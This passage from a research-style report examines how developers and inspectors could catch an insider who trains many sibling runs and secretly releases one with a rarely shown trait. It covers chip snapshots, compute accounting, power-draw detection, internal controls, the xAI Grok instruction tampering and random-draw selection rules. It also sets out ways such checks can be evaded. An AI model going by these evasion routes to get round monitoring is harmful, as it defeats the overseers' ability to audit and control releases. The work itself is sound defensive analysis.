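1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the model weights in its memory and records a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its data, settings, random seed and checkpoints.
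3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns each one, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer supplies the transcript that matches each hash. Short stretches of retraining, on computers that both sides trust, test whether the transcript is genuine without revealing the data.

The inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of the run. If $c$ of a developer's $C$ chips work on it for $T$ days, and each chip takes $f$ snapshots a day on average, a randomly chosen chip holds such evidence with probability

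$$h = \frac{c}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)$$

Inspecting $\ln(0.1)/\ln(1-h)$ chips then gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Shavit's example assumes one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's among 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year, but catching one about 30 times larger would take only 771. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of that larger size anywhere in the world, among 10 million chips of a more powerful kind, which is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

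### What the inspections would reveal about siblings

This system could expose undeclared siblings, though Shavit didn't design it for that. Every snapshot that inspectors sample needs a matching transcript, however small the run. The transcript includes the seed, so inspectors could identify siblings by finding transcripts with the same data and settings but different seeds.

Finding siblings would not be enough, because the rules Shavit has in mind concern each model's size, data or abilities, and 200 honest runs could satisfy all of them. The developer would also need a rule requiring every run to be registered before it starts. A snapshot from an unregistered run would then be a violation in itself.

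A large search would be much easier to catch than a single extra run. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model once takes 7,128 GPU hours, or 297 GPU days. If someone spread that work over a month in a fleet of 100,000 chips, a 90 per cent chance of catching it would require about 24,500 inspections, roughly a quarter of the fleet, according to Shavit's formula. If the selector did 200 such runs in the same month, about 120 inspections would probably catch at least one.

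Smaller jobs could leave no snapshots at all. Repeating only the preference training would leave about three snapshots across the whole fleet, with a 4 per cent chance of leaving none. A fine-tuning job that uses one GPU for a day has about a 90 per cent chance of leaving none. Shavit accepts that the framework does not cover small-scale training, and that fine-tuning an existing model can still do serious harm. Some chips would also be exempt, because the firmware can't easily tell AI training from other work such as climate modelling.

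More frequent snapshots would catch more of these jobs but cost more. Each snapshot pauses a chip and may hold up all the others on the same run. The developer also has to store the checkpoints, which can be terabytes each, and someone has to pay for the retraining. Shavit expects these costs to grow in proportion to the developer's total compute, and suggests that companies would accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than one of 20 per cent.

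A company that wants to catch its own insiders has an easier task than a government does. The company owns the chips, can read the records of the software that assigns jobs to them, and doesn't need to protect its data from an outside inspector. It loses this advantage if the selector controls those records or runs the company.

### Accounting for all the compute

No one appears to have deployed Shavit's full system. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several alternatives, including power meters, whistleblower programmes, and devices that intercept data passing between chips. They expect that people will be able to circumvent the technical methods until research progresses substantially. They also consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, whereas a thousand GPUs could post-train Olmo 3 Instruct in about seven hours.

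Compute accounting comes closer to a complete list of runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer would produce a verifiable receipt for every job and show that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that data-centre operators would need to keep a registry of jobs.

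To rule out cherry-picking, a developer would have to account for nearly all of its GPU time. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs provides 72 million GPU hours in a 30-day month. If 5 per cent of that time were unexplained, it could have been used for 505 hidden Instruct post-training runs. To rule out even one, the developer would have to account for all but about 0.01 per cent of the month's GPU hours.

Power measurements can help find unexplained training, but so far only in simpler settings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one GPU and taught a detector to recognise the current drawn when the GPU was idle or answering prompts. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

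That works because no training was supposed to happen. On a cluster where training is normal, the detector's examples of permitted work would have to include training. Kimpson found that including it could make the detector miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An extra sibling run would be especially hard to detect this way, since it does the same kind of work as the declared run.

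Measurements for a whole building reveal less about small jobs. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a detector found at least 96 per cent of large training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. But smaller training and fine-tuning jobs were always running in the background of the simulated data centre, so the detector did not test for their presence. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, though the limit tightens if the verifier can also repeat the declared work.

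A selector may not need to hide any runs, because they could register 200 sibling runs as ordinary experiments and every receipt would be accurate. Most of Olmo 3's post-training compute went to development, so these entries might not look odd. The register therefore has to link each release to every run that could have supplied it, including sweeps and failed runs.

### Controls inside a company

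Several ordinary security controls would obstruct different steps of the scheme:

| Control | Step it blocks | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log of runs and deletions | Hiding or destroying the unreleased siblings | Administrators who can switch the log off, or anyone with computers outside it |
| Log of every use of a checkpoint | Running the private test unnoticed | Someone who copies the weights elsewhere or passes the test off as routine work |
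| Signed checkpoints | Replacing the chosen run with an unregistered one | Whoever holds the signing keys |
| Separate teams for training and choosing | Acting on the result of the private test | Colluding staff, or an executive in charge of both teams |
| Approval by several people | Pushing a release through alone | Anyone who can waive the rule or replace the approvers |

The log of checkpoint use may be the most valuable of these, because a selector can't avoid testing the candidates. Testing for a rarely shown trait takes about 3,000 conversations per model, so testing 200 siblings would take about 600,000. Someone reviewing the log could ask why anyone had tested so many discarded models so thoroughly. A trait that appears in most conversations would need far less testing, which would be easier to hide among routine evaluations.

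Signed checkpoints help here mainly by stopping someone from agreeing to a fair choice among training runs and then releasing a model from a different run. Like checksums, they can't expose a cherry-picked model.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. The records would include who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave. When a model is selected from several candidates, the records should also include the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting each one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their measures slow development, which discourages companies from adopting them. Storing full details of every training step would also take an enormous amount of storage, but a register of runs needs only a short entry for each.

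### When insiders go around the rules

Insiders have interfered with AI systems in two known incidents, although neither involved choosing among runs. ByteDance reported one of them in October 2024, saying it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. The company said its commercial products were unaffected and that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated.

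The other incident occurred at xAI in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Three months earlier, Grok's instructions had told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who he said had made that change without asking anyone.

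The xAI case is more useful for designing controls because a review process existed and didn't stop the change. A release rule needs software that blocks the deployment of any model without the required approvals. Users noticed Grok's behaviour quickly, but someone choosing among training runs would look for a trait that few users ever see.

Rules that bind executives need at least one approver whom the executives can't dismiss or overrule. An outside evaluator could hold a copy of the register and one of the keys needed for release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a commitment to embed independent evaluators with deeper access to the company's models and internal information, which might make this practical. It does not mention giving them control over which run the company releases.

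The roadmap also sets a goal of having central records of all critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. AI would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI models. If "critical" covers sweeps and discarded checkpoints, the records could serve as the register that defenders need. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Such a check would help against a weight swap but not against cherry-picking.

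Exceptions can weaken controls like these. One goal in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, allowed the company's Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a temporary internal deployment before an alignment audit was complete. Anthropic expected this would usually happen, and promised to examine these decisions in its risk reports. It retired the goal in October 2026. A selection rule would also have to apply before internal deployment, because a model that helps with research could influence the choice of its successors.

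A log can also have unintended gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting disabled both safety filters and logging on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. The missing logs were of conversations, but a register of training runs could fail the same way. Regularly comparing the register with independent records, such as electricity use and GPU hours, would help reveal missing entries.

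Companies may also need to define safety incidents more broadly. In policy text from Anthropic, a "critical safety incident" includes the unauthorised and malicious modification of a model's weights. Someone who only chooses among training runs doesn't modify any weights, so cherry-picking, even if discovered, might not qualify until the model had caused harm or used deception to subvert the developer's controls.

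### A selection rule written in advance

A selection rule is useful only if the developer fixes it before seeing the candidates. *ufakzeka-karar*, the small Turkish model trained with three seeds for every recipe, is an example. Its developers had already read the test results of two earlier versions, which made it tempting to adjust the final version until it did well on the same test. They therefore wrote down its protocol before creating any of its data, code or runs.

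*ufakzeka-karar* describes the rule its developers used to choose among six models, which they trained using three seeds for each of two datasets. To qualify, a model had to catch at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts to manipulate it through its input, and four did. The rule then chose the qualifying model with the best score on a set of customer-support questions, and allowed no tuning afterwards. The paper reports that the rule and its result ship with the code, so outsiders can check that the developers followed it.

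A fixed selection rule can still measure the wrong thing. The chosen model correctly passed 161 of 170 harmless messages in the development set (95 per cent), but only 128 of 201 in the final benchmark (64 per cent), where the harmless messages resembled attacks. A selector who helped write the rule could exploit a gap like this.

### Choosing by score, by lot or by retraining

Suppose that 20 siblings pass all the developer's checks and the selector knows that one of them has the trait. If the selector has a free choice, they can release that model every time. If a random draw decides, the chance is

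$$\frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

The draw also removes the advantage of having many candidates. If 1 per cent of passing runs have the trait, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 has it, and a selector free to choose could then release that model. With the draw, the chance of releasing a model with the trait is 1 per cent, the same as if the developer had trained a single model.

To make the draw fair, the developer could publish a hash, $L$, of the numbered list of passing runs, wait for a random value, $B$, from a public beacon, and release run number

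$$j = 1 + \big(H(L \circ B) \bmod 20\big)$$

The selector could still interfere by raising the pass mark after seeing the scores. If only four runs then remain, including their favourite, its chance of being drawn rises to 25 per cent. Entering five checkpoints of the favourite among 20 entries has the same effect. If the selector finds excuses to repeat the draw, they have a better than even chance of getting the favourite within 14 attempts. The developer therefore has to fix the pass mark in advance, allow one entry per run and accept the first draw.

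The main drawback of choosing at random among the passing runs is lower performance. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and a random draw gives up that advantage. The loss would be about 0.2 percentage points for D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, whose accuracy on ordinary photographs had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. It would be about 8 points for the Greek reasoning models, which had an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points, and few developers would accept a loss that large. The true loss would be smaller where the top score is partly luck.

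Drawing at random from only the five best runs is a compromise that gives up about 0.65 standard deviations of score, compared with 1.87 for drawing from all the runs. If the trait is unrelated to the score, a favoured run has a one in four chance of reaching the top five and then a 20 per cent chance of release, so its overall chance is still 5 per cent.

By the same reasoning, releasing the top scorer gives the selector's favourite run a 5 per cent chance of release, with no loss of performance, if their preference is unrelated to the score. This holds only if the selector can't influence the score or the choice of measure. If they could choose among ten unrelated measures after seeing the results, their favourite would come top on at least one about 40 per cent of the time.

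A third option is for a second team to retrain the model with a new seed and release the result, whatever the first team found. The selector then gains nothing from searching among seeds, even if some of the runs were never registered. This requires one more post-training run. The second team must release its first successful run, because otherwise it could select among runs itself.

The table compares these options for 20 passing runs and a trait that appears in 1 per cent of them, unrelated to the score:

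| How the developer chooses | Chance of releasing the trait | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | What a selector might still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector chooses freely | 18% | Depends on the selector | The choice itself |
| Top scorer on a fixed measure | 1% | 1.87 | The measure |
| Random draw from the best five | 1% | 1.21 | The measure and the draw |
| Random draw from all 20 | 1% | 0 | The pass mark and the draw |
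| Second team retrains | 1% | 0 | The recipe |

For an ordinary release, choosing the top scorer on a measure fixed in advance seems the best value, because it removes most of the selector's freedom and costs almost nothing. A random draw or retraining makes more sense when the likely harm is severe and the scores differ little. A developer with no other need for 20 sibling runs could train one declared run instead, which protects against selection as well as a random draw does and costs a twentieth as much.

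None of these rules removes a trait that the recipe or the pretrained checkpoint makes common. If a selector has persuaded colleagues to adopt settings that produce the trait in half of all runs, the developer would still release a model with the trait half the time, even if a random draw or a second team chose the run. The developer would therefore need to register the alternatives and apply a selection rule at each stage of training, including the choice of recipe.
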